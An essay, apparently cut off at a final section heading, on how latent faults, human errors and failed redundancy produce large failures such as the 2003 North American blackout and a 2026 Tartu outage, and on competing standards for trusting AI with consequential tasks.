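# Human error and software flaws in large-scale failures, and what they imply for trusting AI with consequential tasks

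## How faults and human errors become large failures

Power grids, cloud computing services and air traffic control systems rarely fail on a large scale. When one does, investigators usually find several causes: an unnoticed defect in equipment or software, a person who made a mistake or failed to act, and often a safeguard that was not working. People now cite these failures when they argue about how far to trust artificial intelligence with tasks where a failure does serious harm. Readers of the same accident reports draw different conclusions. Some hold that an AI system need only do better than the people it replaces, some want it to meet a stricter standard, and others say that nobody can judge the system apart from the people and equipment around it. Following the argument requires some terms from engineering and psychology, and some care with one statistic, the share of accidents caused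 by human error.

### From fault to failure

Engineers distinguish faults from failures. A *fault* is a defect in software, hardware or a setting, and it may do nothing for years. A *failure* is the moment a system stops delivering the service it should. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and two colleagues that tried to settle the field's vocabulary, puts a wrong internal state between the two. The paper calls this state an "error", which is different from a person's error. When something activates a fault, part of the system enters a wrong state, which produces further wrong states in the parts that rely on it. The system fails when these wrong states affect the service users receive.

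Suppose a programmer forgets about leap years. The fault exists from the day she writes the code, but on most days it has no effect. On 29 February the date activates the fault, and the program stores the wrong date. If a correction overwrites that date before anything uses it, nobody notices. But if the program uses it to check whether a security certificate is still valid, every customer may be locked out.

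A *latent fault* is one already present that shows itself only under particular conditions, so it can survive a long time. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the faults left in large, complex software need a rare combination of internal state and outside requests to set them off, and engineers can find them very hard to reproduce even afterwards. This is partly because testing and daily use expose the faults that ordinary conditions trigger, leaving mostly those that need unusual ones. Some appear only when the load on a system passes a certain level and upsets the timing of its operations. A *race condition*, a fault in which the result depends on the accidental timing of two processes, can stay hidden this way.

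Hardware has latent faults too. *Järelevalvemenetluse aruanne elektrikatkestusest Saaremaal 2019* (2023), a report by the Estonian competition authority, Konkurentsiamet, on a power cut on the island of Saaremaa, traces one defect back to 2012. A contractor rebuilding a substation had fitted a cable end with a kit meant for insulation 36.2 to 40 millimetres across, but the cable's insulation measured about 33. An inspection later found signs of the defect, and the repair was due in January 2019. The wrong kit was both a hardware fault and an installer's error, which makes it hard to classify when counting the causes of failures.

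### Errors at the controls and the conditions behind them

A *human error* is an action or omission that departs from what the person intended or from what the situation required. In *Understanding adverse events*, the psychologist James Reason (1995) separated errors of execution from errors of planning. In a slip or lapse, the plan is sound but the execution goes wrong, as when a technician means to open switch 14 but opens switch 41, or forgets a step. In a mistake, the technician does what he intended, but the plan is wrong because he applied a rule that didn't fit or, having no rule to apply, reasoned his way to the wrong answer. Reason treated violations as a separate category. A technician who skips a check he knows is required has the information he needs, but the problem is his motive, which may be no worse than a wish to finish on time. These distinctions matter because the remedies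 differ. Clearer switch labels help prevent slips, but they do little against a wrong plan and nothing against a skipped check.

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) distinguished between the people at the controls and the people far from them. Pilots, air traffic controllers and control-room staff commit active errors, which do their damage at once. Designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff make decisions whose damage may stay hidden until a local event brings it out. Reason compared these hidden weaknesses to pathogens in a body. In a later paper, *Human error* (2000), he called them latent conditions and wrote that the decisions behind them "may be mistaken, but they need not be".

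The Chernobyl nuclear accident resulted from both the operators' actions and an earlier planning decision. The operators broke plant procedures and switched off successive safety systems. But the plan for the test they were running already required them to switch off the emergency core cooling, and they disabled the remaining defences while improvising in a power range that was unfamiliar and increasingly unstable. An inquiry that examined only what happened in the control room would find the violations but miss the earlier decision to run the test without emergency cooling.

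Reason drew managers' decisions, working conditions and defences as planes standing one behind another, with an accident needing an open path through all of them. Safety specialists know the later version of the drawing as the Swiss cheese model, in which the weaknesses are holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. Citing the sociologist Charles Perrow, Reason added that more complex and tightly coupled systems will hold more latent conditions. He advised focusing safety work on latent conditions because people with enough access and knowledge can look for them in advance, while nobody can foresee all the local triggers.

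He acknowledged that the terms of the comparison were still "unacceptably vague", and that it would be useless if investigators could recognise latent conditions only after an accident had exposed them. That is still a good objection, and how far anyone can find such conditions beforehand is an empirical question.

### Redundancy, common causes and cascades

*Redundancy* means spare components or independent checks that take over when one fails. Elering, which runs Estonia's high-voltage grid, explained in *Saturday's technical malfunction at Balti substation did not pose risk* (2019) that a fault in one piece of equipment should not leave consumers without power, because computers should switch the supply to backup equipment. Redundancy had not worked in the incident Elering was describing, when a single current transformer, a device for measuring current, failed and large transformers that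 should have stayed in service shut down.

A spare is less useful if whatever disables the original can also disable the spare. Suppose each of two pumps fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million attempts. But if one wrong setting, copied to both, also disables the pair once in 10,000 attempts, the pair fails about a hundred times as often, and adding a third pump with the same setting barely helps. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several components fail at once for the same reason. Software is especially prone to it. Avižienis and colleagues point out that identical copies protect well against physical wear, assuming hardware components fail independently, but not against a design fault that the same conditions reliably trigger, since every copy contains it. To protect against design faults, engineers need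 separately designed versions, which cost more.

Redundancy also makes failures harder to notice. When a spare takes over from a failed part, service continues, and operators may not know they are running without a reserve unless something reports the loss. In 1990, Reason made the same criticism of layered defences in general, saying that they make a system opaque to the people who control it.

In a *cascade*, a failure spreads because each failed part shifts its load or disturbance onto others. *Electricity supply disruption in Riga and Latvia*, from Latvia's transmission company AST, describes an example. After a short circuit, automatic protection disconnected a 330-kilovolt cable within 80 milliseconds, faster than any person could. Other automatic protective devices, meant to divide the network and prevent overloads, then spread the outage by splitting the 110-kilovolt grid, and 27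 substations lost their connection.

### The Tartu outage of June 2026

A smaller case had most of these elements. At 17:07 on 9 June 2026, a short circuit put a large substation out of service in Tartu, Estonia's second city. Nine days later, Elering reported that scheduled maintenance had left the grid with less reserve than usual, the control of a device had malfunctioned, and a contractor had made several mistakes, according to ERR News' *Tartu power outage caused by mix of maintenance error and malfunction*.

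The maintenance had reduced the redundancy. In Reason's terms it was a latent condition, which need not come from a bad decision. It was not a fault, and on the evidence it was not an error either, since grid companies have to maintain their equipment and they schedule the work in advance. The malfunction was a fault that had become active. It is unclear from Elering's summary whether that fault had been latent for years or arose that afternoon.

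The contractor's mistakes were human errors, and probably active ones, since the power went off during planned switching operations. Tähismaa (2026) reported the timing that day for a South Estonian news site, in *Tartus oli ulatuslik elektrikatkestus*. Outsiders can't classify the errors more precisely because the Estonian statement uses the word *eksimus*, which can mean either a slip of the hand or a wrong plan.

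The substation failed at 17:07, cutting the supply to everything that depended on it. The effects varied with local backup power. Traffic lights went out and traffic stopped. Tartu University Hospital lost its main supply but switched to backup generators, and a spokesperson quoted in ERR News' *Widespread power outage hits Tartu and South Estonia* said that, as far as the hospital knew, its information systems were unaffected. The outage spread from one lost substation to those it supplied, and Elering's account contains no sign of a cascade in the strict sense, in which load shifts onto other lines until they also fail. Elering's staff began restoring power at 17:11 and had re-energised the last substation by 17:27. The local distribution company had reconnected the remaining customers by 17:45, according to Tähismaa (2026) in *Elering*.

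Elering board member Reigo Kebja said that an event of this size does not usually have a single cause. Elering was examining its own network, so it had some interest in spreading the blame over circumstances. Still, his remark fits the design rule Elering had described in 2019, that one faulty device should not cut off consumers. Under that rule, an outage on this scale suggests that something else had gone wrong or was missing.

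As Tartu also helps to show, a task is *consequential* when the harm from a failure is large, fast or hard to undo. Switching at a major substation is consequential because the harm is large and fast, though people could reverse the outage itself in well under an hour. Deleting the only copy of a patient's records harms one person, but permanently. Avižienis and colleagues grade failures by comparing the harm with the benefit of the service when it works. Their grades range from minor failures, where harm and benefit are similar in size, to catastrophic ones, where the harm is orders of magnitude greater or beyond comparison.

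### What share of failures is human error?

People who want to replace human operators with machines often cite the percentage of accidents due to human error. That percentage depends heavily on where investigators stopped tracing causes. Reason's 1990 paper includes an example from 1985, when the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, analysed 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants and identified 387 root causes. It classed 52 percent of them as human performance problems, 33 percent as design deficiencies and 7 percent as manufacturing deficiencies, with external and unknown causes making up the rest. "Half of all causes are human error" would be a fair summary, but other summaries would be equally fair.

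| Where the inquiry stops | What counts as human error | Share of the 387 causes |
|---|---|---|
| At the operators | Causes that operators initiated | about 8% |
| At the running of the plant | All human performance problems | 52% |
| At the designers and manufacturers | Human performance, design and manufacturing | 92% |

Reason himself gives the 8 and 92 percent figures. The middle figure, 52 percent, is no more reliable than those two. Its largest group, 43 percent of it, consists of deficient procedures or documentation, and counting these as equipment faults rather than staff errors would lower the 52 percent to about 30. The analysts also found more than two causes per event, so the share of *events* involving human error could be far higher than the share of *causes*. The data are four decades old and cover one industry, so they are no guide to present rates, but the same arithmetic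 would apply to newer figures.

Software makes the boundary even harder to draw. Avižienis and colleagues class a typical software flaw as human-made because a developer introduced it unintentionally. One table can therefore list the forgotten leap year as a software failure and another as human error, without either being wrong. According to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, the assumptions in an accident model also shape how analysts carry out the analysis, and therefore its results. For example, Chester (2013), in *Human and Organizational Factors*, treats a tripped power line as the origin of the 2003 North American blackout and the organisations' poor monitoring and response as its cause.

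*Hindsight bias* is the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was easy to foresee. Avižienis and colleagues observe that many deliberate decisions come to look like faults only after something has failed. The maintenance plan in Tartu was routine on 8 June and one of the causes of an outage by the evening of 9 June, though it had not changed. Reason's argument that human failures dominated the disasters of the 1980s is also vulnerable to this bias. It rests partly on investigators' later judgments that the right human action could have prevented or softened even the disasters that began with a faulty component. By that test, almost any technical failure becomes a human one, since somebody could nearly always have done something to prevent or soften it.

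A count of causes also omits the times operators stopped a fault from becoming a failure, because those produce no accident report. Anyone estimating the benefit of replacing operators needs that number but seldom has it. In the nuclear figures, operators account for about 8 percent of the causes. Software that took over their work could remove at most that share and would add faults of its own, while the same people as before would handle the manuals, maintenance and design. The whole 52 percent would be a possible gain only if AI also wrote the procedures, trained the staff and planned the work.

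## Three views of what past failures imply for AI

Software that took over the operators' work would have its own faults, so whoever installs it has to decide how good it must be. Writers on AI and on accidents have given three main answers.

These writers were mostly discussing lending, driving, medical forecasts and chemical plants rather than power grids or cloud services, and their arguments don't always carry over to large infrastructure.

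### The human benchmark

The *human benchmark* is the rule that a machine is good enough when it does no worse than the people who now do the task. The argument for it is that someone or something has to make each decision, and the people who make it now sometimes cause disasters. If a regulator demands perfection and rejects a machine that errs less often than they do, those people will go on making errors the machine would have avoided.

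The Harvard economist Jason Furman argues in *Regulating AI* that regulators should compare AI with humans, "not to the Almighty". He wants them to weigh the harm from delay, such as cancer deaths from slower drug discovery, alongside the risks. He also argues that even requiring AI to match human performance is too strict, because AI offers convenience and has more room to improve than people have. This is harder to defend, because AI that performs worse than people harms somebody now, and those who benefit from a better version later may be different people.

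Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, proposed in *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* (Castro, 2023) that the law should permit and prohibit the same actions for AI systems as for people. For example, if a security guard may check the identity of people entering a building, software should be allowed to do so too. He considers higher standards for AI, and obligations that apply only to AI, "pro-human bias" because they give firms a reason to keep using people. He also wants regulators to set rules for results and let firms choose their methods. A lender, for example, would have to show that its credit model assesses risk accurately for every protected group, but could choose its own training data.

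Castro argues against the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on people who propose a technology that may do harm. ITIF (2019) complained that some AI policies focus too much on "hypothetical worst-case scenarios". That complaint may be fair for lending, but for a grid company the worst cases are the main reason to worry, and several have already happened.

Castro told Reuters, in a remark ITIF quotes, that a higher standard implies automated decisions are inherently less trustworthy than human ones, "which is not the case". The oldest evidence on his side comes from a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl, which compared two ways of predicting what people will do. In the clinical method, an expert reviews the information and forms a judgment. In the mechanical or statistical method, an equation combines the information in the same way every time. A parole officer using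 the clinical method might read a prisoner's file and form an impression, while the mechanical method would add up fixed points for age and earlier convictions.

Four decades later, Meehl returned to the question with Grove in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, which reviewed 136 studies and found the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, used meta-analysis to pool earlier studies of predictions about human health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10 percent more accurate on average, but they were substantially better in fewer than half of the studies (33 to 47 percent, depending on the analysis). Even an equation that is only as accurate as an expert may be worth using,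 since it costs little to run and isn't affected by fatigue.

This research is a good reason not to assume that expert judgment is safer. But it covers tasks in which both methods start from data already collected, and researchers can check the predictions against what later happened to many people. A grid operator in an emergency first has to work out which data matter, and may face that emergency once in a career. A weighted sum of test scores is also very different from a modern AI model. The studies therefore do not show that any particular AI system would do better than control-room operators.

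One objection to the human benchmark is that nobody can hold a machine to account. People who raise it often share a picture of a 1979 IBM presentation slide with the words "a computer can never be held accountable". The blogger Andy Masley replies in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* that social punishment is only a means to better behaviour, and a clumsy one. Engineers can monitor a computer constantly, find out what went wrong and reprogram it, which he compares to performing neurosurgery on an employee. He imagines a company with 20 million representatives, a few of whom give customers terrible advice. If they are software, the company can replace all 20 million with better ones.

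The example also suggests an answer to the worry that machines repeat the same mistake everywhere, because a correction can reach every copy too. But somebody first has to notice the mistake and know what to change, and the damage may be done by then.

Castro regards a higher standard for machines as a bias to get rid of. But Masley thinks people already hold computers to much higher standards of accountability, and he wants to keep it that way. He objects only to the idea that computers are less accountable than people.

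### The stricter standard

If an AI system and a team of human operators each get one decision in 10,000 wrong, and their mistakes do equal harm on average, they are equally acceptable by the human benchmark. People who favour a stricter standard argue that the AI can still be more dangerous, because its mistakes can happen everywhere at once, are unlike human mistakes and hard to foresee, and nobody is accountable for them. On this view, an AI that only matches people on average would be the worse choice.

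Identical copies of software are especially prone to common-cause failures, such as making the same mistake everywhere at once. Human operators differ in training, habits and mood, so they seldom make the same slip at the same time. Different companies' products can also share a weakness. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warned of this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), although they oppose most precautionary restrictions on AI. When many applications rely on one model, an attacker can exploit the same vulnerability in all of them, much as worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. An accident could spread the same way, and how much risk this adds depends on how often the copies' errors coincide.

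Unfamiliar mistakes are a problem because the defences people have built over centuries are designed for familiar ones. Hospital staff count surgical instruments so that none are left inside the patient, casinos rotate their dealers, and bookkeepers enter every transaction twice. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) argues that human mistakes follow patterns that make such defences possible. People err at the edges of their knowledge, and more often when they are tired or distracted. Someone who makes one mistake in calculus usually makes others, and people who are bad at calculus will often admit it.

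Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, made mistakes that Schneier and Sanders found much harder to anticipate. The errors occurred in all kinds of subjects and were worded as confidently as correct answers. A model might be as likely to produce the claim that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus question wrong, so someone supervising it can't save time by checking only the hard questions.

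Schneier and Sanders were describing the models of January 2025, and newer ones may err differently. They also noticed that models resemble people in some ways. For example, slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's answer, as it can in an opinion poll. Asking the same question repeatedly in slightly different ways and combining the answers is a safeguard that works better on machines than on people.

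They argue that organisations should confine AI to applications that suit its actual abilities and consider the possible consequences of its mistakes, just as organisations tend not to give decision-making jobs to people who make random, incomprehensible mistakes. This is more modest than demanding fewer errors. It is close to the equal treatment Castro asks for, except that they look at the kind of mistake as well as the number.

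The argument about answerability applies whatever the error rate. The philosopher Trystan Goetze set it out in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023), using the example of a loan. If a bank employee turns an applicant down, the applicant can ask for the reasons, dispute them and complain to a supervisor or a regulator. If software makes the decision, the applicant may get no reasons and may not know where to complain. More accurate software would turn down fewer people wrongly, but somebody should still answer for the errors that remain.

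Automated decision systems are software that makes or carries out decisions a person would otherwise make, and it is hard to say who is responsible for those decisions. On the standard philosophical account, people are responsible for something if they controlled the actions that caused it and could have known what they were doing. But an automated system may act without anyone's approval, in which case nobody controlled the particular decision. If even specialists can't explain the system, perhaps nobody could have known what it would decide either. Large teams also build and run these systems, which can leave each member with only a small share of the responsibility. Writers on computer ethics call this a *responsibility gap*.

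Two older proposals for closing the gap are strict liability, which would make developers pay for the harm their software causes even if they did nothing wrong, and enforceable professional standards like those for doctors. Goetze considers these partial solutions and compares developers with parents. When a child breaks a neighbour's window, people don't blame the father as if he had thrown the stone, but they expect him to apologise, explain and put things right. Goetze thinks developers, and the institutions that use their systems, should take responsibility in the same way, and should replace any system if they can't explain how it reaches its decisions. Taken literally, that would rule out some very accurate systems.

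Goetze and Masley both start from the IBM slide, but they mean different things by accountability. Masley cares about preventing future mistakes, while Goetze also cares about what somebody owes the person already harmed. Reprogramming the bank's software may help future applicants, but it doesn't give the woman who was wrongly refused an explanation or a loan.

Part of Goetze's argument also applies to human institutions, because responsibility is hard to pin down in a large organisation even when it uses no AI. The Tartu outage had several causes, and it is not obvious that any one person should answer for the combination. So a responsibility gap is a reason for caution about AI only where AI widens it.

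Supporters of the human benchmark object that a stricter standard leaves people in charge, even where they are more dangerous than the machine, while everyone waits for a better one. The best reply is that a stricter standard can limit AI to suitable tasks, or require a named company to answer for its decisions, rather than demand a lower error rate. Neither rule makes anyone wait for near-perfection, which some people do demand of driverless cars, and waiting for it leads to more deaths. But a company that has to answer for everything its software decides may prefer to keep its human operators, and their errors would then continue.

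### Judging the whole arrangement

People who study accidents tend to assess a machine together with its operators, managers, backup equipment and regulators, because they think large failures come from the combination. Perrow, the sociologist whom Reason cited, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems would have accidents whoever ran them. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 prompted his argument, which rests on two properties of systems. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to stop and think. If a system has both properties, small faults will sooner or later combine in an unexpected way and spread before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they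 follow from the system's structure, even though they may be very rare.

Adding safety devices may not help, because each new device is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow also thought no organisation could manage such a system perfectly, because handling unexpected interactions requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control. He concluded that societies should abandon a few technologies, including nuclear power.

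If Perrow was right, replacing the operators with AI will not by itself prevent these accidents. AI might make fewer slips, but it would also add interactions that nobody planned, and if it acted faster than people, there would be even less time to intervene.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied that some organisations run complex and dangerous systems for years with very few serious accidents. They called these *high-reliability organisations*, and studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company. They attributed the good safety records to how people work there. Staff train constantly, check each other and report small errors before they grow. In an emergency, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, regardless of rank. This would answer Perrow's point about control,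 since the same organisation can follow strict procedures during normal operations and improvise when something goes wrong.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found so many close calls behind an apparently excellent record that he leaned towards Perrow. A good record is weak evidence of safety when the accident might happen only once in a century. If the Berkeley researchers were right, good organisation can make a hazardous technology fairly safe, which is encouraging for AI. But the good habits belonged to experienced people, and a company that replaced most of its staff with software might lose them.

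Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that accidents need not start with something breaking. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) builds on a theory she first presented about two decades earlier in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. She treats safety as a problem of control. Every system must stay within certain limits, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. A controller, which can be a person or a program, chooses actions using a *process model*, its representation of the system's current state. Feedback from the system keeps this model up to date. If the feedback is missing or misleading, the controller may take the system past its limits even though every component is working as its designers intended.

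For example, suppose a control-room screen still shows a power line in service ten minutes after the line has shut down. The operator assumes the line is carrying power, and her next decisions overload another one. An AI system with the same data could easily make the same mistake, only sooner. The control room needs better feedback, and comparing the operator's error rate with the AI's would not reveal that.

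Leveson's examples come mostly from the oil and chemical industries. Before the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery, safety there depended partly on operators taking the right action in time. But their procedures were inadequate and the control board gave them inaccurate information. Alarms and level sensors weren't working, managers had put off maintenance, and trailers were too close to a hazardous unit. Replacing the operators would not have fixed most of these problems.

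The control software at a Shell plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, had features that designers had included on purpose but that made the chemical reaction harder for operators to control. According to Leveson, most losses involving software happen like this. The program does what its developers intended, but they had wrong or incomplete ideas about what it needed to do. She therefore says that software does not "fail" unless the computer it runs on does. This is partly a matter of words, since one could also call a wrong requirement a design fault. But it matters in practice, because testing whether a program meets its requirements won't show that a requirement is wrong.

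Leveson says little about AI specifically, but she expects it to worsen one kind of operator error. Automation has already changed the operator's job from controlling equipment to supervising the programs that control it, and operators now do the wrong thing because they are confused about the state of the system. Leveson developed the method she recommends, and she acknowledges that scientific comparisons with the older methods are only beginning.

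If nobody can find every hazard in advance, it makes sense to prepare for the ones that get through. Narayanan and Kapoor call this *resilience*, borrowing Marchant and Stevens's definition of it as a system's capacity to deal with harm. Marchant and Stevens compared it with three other ways of governing a new technology: analysing the risks beforehand, taking precautions, and making someone liable afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with them that the first two suit AI poorly, because its risks are hard to ascertain before deployment. Resilience also requires work in advance, but its aim is to limit the damage. The backup generators at Tartu University Hospital, for example, did not prevent the power cut, but they made it much less dangerous.

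Narayanan and Kapoor recommend early warning systems for AI, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, legal protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and more money for research on risks. They regard these measures as sensible however AI develops. They more cautiously support competition between AI developers, including the open release of models, though they accept that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

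They worry less than Leveson about what happens before a system goes into use. They argue that an AI system would have to perform reliably in less critical settings long before anyone gave it consequential decisions. Their own essay contains a counterexample, a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law after evidently inadequate testing. The stakes were low compared with a power grid, but the case shows that an organisation can put a system into use without first establishing that it is reliable.

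Critics object that AI may create dangers too new for society to absorb. Kapoor and Narayanan answered a version of this objection, made by the journalist Derek Thompson, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They pointed to computer worms, which were also new and caused billions of dollars in damage. Better operating systems, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported vulnerabilities brought the threat under control without restrictions on access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the process was painful and that governments have so far done too little to build resilience. Their reply is mainly about deliberate misuse. Accidents involve no attacker to defend against, but they may still cause permanent harm, including deaths, that resilience can do little to repair.

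Regulators may object, more practically, that "judge the whole arrangement" doesn't give them a pass mark. Leveson would have engineers identify the safety limits at the start of a project and ask whether the planned controls can enforce them. If they wait until the system is finished, changes are expensive and everyone is under pressure to find nothing seriously wrong. She cites the inquiry into the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan, which concluded that the safety assessment had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe rather than looking for unsafe features. Her method gives regulators something definite to examine, but it doesn't produce a single number for comparing a machine with a person.

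### Where the views part

Someone could accept parts of all three views without contradiction. A company might use the human benchmark for routine decisions, apply a stricter standard where one error could black out a country, and assess the control room as a whole in both cases. The remaining disagreements concern six questions, and evidence could at least partly answer most of them.

1. What actually fails? The benefit of replacing operators depends on how many large failures they cause. The percentages from the nuclear industry can't settle that, so it is necessary to look at what investigators found in particular cases.

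2. Can engineers find faults beforehand? If they can find nearly all of them, regulators could reasonably insist on it before allowing AI to do consequential work. Leveson thinks this is infeasible for a finished system with millions of lines of software. The case for resilience also assumes that some faults will get through.

3. Do AI errors strike together? An average error rate is a reasonable guide when errors are independent and each does limited harm. It is a poor guide if a thousand copies can fail in the same minute.

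4. Can people catch the errors? A human supervisor is an obvious compromise between using AI and distrusting it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect human control to remain central. But if Schneier and Sanders are right, supervisors won't know where to look, and if Leveson is right, they may not understand what the system is doing.

5. Can anyone show that a machine is better? Castro's proposal depends on measuring performance. That is feasible for a lender with thousands of loans, but much less so for a failure that happens once in decades. Narayanan and Kapoor say that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis, because there are neither enough similar past events nor precise models to work from. They were discussing catastrophic risks from AI, but rare infrastructure failures raise a milder form of the same problem.

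6. Is there a double standard, and is it justified? Naughton, in *Biased machines may be easier to fix than biased humans*, describes AI researchers' annoyance that a death involving a driverless car causes an outcry, while nearly 40,000 people a year die in crashes involving conventional vehicles in the United States. Experiments can show whether people judge machines more harshly for the same mistake. Whether they should depends partly on the answers to the other questions. If AI errors really do strike together, or leave victims with nobody to turn to, then some extra harshness is reasonable.

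## What caused the large power blackouts

Inquiries into large blackouts are the best evidence on what fails, because investigators can get logs, phone recordings and equipment data that outsiders never see. Two inquiries are detailed enough for readers to follow events almost minute by minute. They cover the blackout of 14 August 2003 in the United States and Canada, which built up over an afternoon, and the one of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal, which took about 90 seconds.

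### An afternoon in Ohio

In 2003 an estimated 50 million people lost power in eight American states and the Canadian province of Ontario. Parts of the United States were without power for four days, and estimates of the cost to the country range from $4 billion to $10 billion. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the blackout started in northern Ohio, in the area served by the utility FirstEnergy.

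Grid operators must keep the system able to lose any one line or generator without overloading the rest. After a loss, they have 30 minutes to adjust the system so that it could survive another. Two programs help them check whether they are meeting these requirements. A *state estimator* uses measurements from part of the network to calculate the voltages and power flows across all of it. *Contingency analysis* simulates the loss of particular lines or generators to see what would overload. FirstEnergy had both programs, but its staff apparently never consulted the contingency analysis that afternoon. The regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), had its own versions and was supposed to warn utilities of danger.

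At about 12:15, MISO's state estimator produced a result with too large an error. A line was out of service, but nobody had yet set up the automatic link that would have updated its status in the program. An analyst corrected the status by hand and had good results from both programs by 13:07. While troubleshooting, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes. He forgot to switch it back on, which Reason would class as a lapse, and went to lunch.

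MISO staff noticed at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but the estimator failed again. The Stuart-Atlanta line in southern Ohio, which also had no automatic link to the program, had touched a tree and shut down at 14:02. At 15:09 a MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer working on the problem that the line was in service, and the engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to get the estimator to work with a model that wrongly included it. Both programs were fully working again at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

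Meanwhile the grid around Cleveland had become weaker. A large generating unit at Eastlake shut down at 13:31. Two other units that normally supported the area were already out of service, so FirstEnergy had to import more power from farther away. Every line was still well within its limits. The investigators' simulations show that with Eastlake running, the system could have lost the first of the lines that later failed and still withstood another loss. But they did not think the shutdown had started the blackout, and they gave more weight to problems with FirstEnergy's computers and trees.

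### The alarm fault

FirstEnergy's operators relied on alarms to tell them when a line had disconnected or a voltage had passed its limit. The last valid alarm came in at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled, and the operators didn't know because the system had no alarm for that failure.

Unprocessed data piled up, and at 14:41 the server running the stalled program failed. A backup server took over automatically, as designed, but it received the stalled program too and failed 13 minutes later. The backup had been working until then, so this was a common-cause failure. With both servers down, the operators' screens, which normally refreshed within three seconds, sometimes took 59 seconds. Pens on the control room's paper charts drew flat lines, and the investigators found no sign that anybody noticed.

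Each failed server automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff. They restarted the main server and considered it repaired because diagnostics showed every process running by 15:08. They did not check with the operators that the alarms worked. The operators did not know the alarms had stopped, and first mentioned a problem to the computer staff at 15:42. During most of this time, the system was still collecting accurate measurements and sending them to neighbouring control rooms.

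The alarm program had stalled because of a race condition. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* describes how engineers at GE Energy, which made the system, found it. Two processes needed to write to the same data structure, and one should have waited for the other, but a coding error allowed both to get access at once. This could happen only during a window of a few milliseconds. On 14 August it did, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

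The engineers searched roughly a million lines of code and reproduced the crash in a Florida laboratory about eight weeks after the blackout. They had to insert delays into the program while feeding it alarm signals, to make a collision more likely. GE Energy sent a correction to more than 100 utilities. Mike Unum, a manager there, said the fault had never appeared in over three million hours of operation, but a long record without a visible failure does not rule out a fault.

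FirstEnergy staff told the investigators that the alarm program had failed before, in other ways, and one operator said that its failure did not surprise him. The company was not running the latest version of the software and had already decided to replace it. The operators could not reasonably have foreseen this obscure race condition, but someone could have foreseen that the alarms might stop. A simple automatic check that the alarms were still running would have detected the failure, whatever its cause.

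### Trees and telephone calls

Between 15:05 and 15:42, three of FirstEnergy's 345-kilovolt lines shut down after touching trees that had grown into space the company should have kept clear. Heavy loads heat lines and make them sag, but the Task Force rejected this as the explanation. The first line, Harding-Chamberlin, was carrying only 44 percent of its rated load. The second, Hanna-Juniper, was at 88 percent, and the third, Star-South Canton, was at 93 percent of its emergency rating.

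FirstEnergy cleared trees from around its lines on a five-year cycle, which was common in the industry. A specialist study for the inquiry concluded that common practice wasn't good enough. On the day of the blackout, a tree-trimming crew was working three spans from where the Hanna-Juniper line touched a tree. The crew saw the contact and reported it, but named a different line. The operator could see power flowing on that line, so the report only added to the confusion.

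Several other people tried to tell FirstEnergy that something was wrong. American Electric Power (AEP), the neighbouring utility, phoned at 14:32 about a shared line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm and said they had seen nothing. AEP called again at 15:19, with confirmation from its equipment, and got the same answer. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant phoned three times in about ten minutes to report voltage spikes, and eventually warned that the plant might soon shut down. By then FirstEnergy's operators believed there was a problem, but they thought it was on another company's network.

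The operators took the absence of alarms as evidence that their own system was fine. It was also hard for them to put the clues together, because the operator responsible for voltage worked across the hall from those responsible for the lines, they kept separate handwritten logs, and they rarely passed on what callers had told them. Their control room also lacked the large wall map of the network that many others had. At 15:42 one operator told the computer staff that they had "something seriously sick", but FirstEnergy never formally declared an emergency.

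As each large line shut down, its load moved to the remaining ones and to the smaller 138-kilovolt network. Starting at 15:39, sixteen of the smaller lines failed too, blacking out customers in and around Akron. At 16:05:57 another 345-kilovolt line, Sammis-Star, disconnected, though it hadn't touched a tree. Its protective relay, a device that disconnects a line when the measurements look dangerous, had detected low voltage and very high current, which a short circuit also produces. The loss of Sammis-Star cut the main path for power from eastern Ohio into the north of the state. Other lines and generators then disconnected automatically to avoid damage, and by 16:12 the northeastern grid had broken into separate pieces.

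### What would have stopped it

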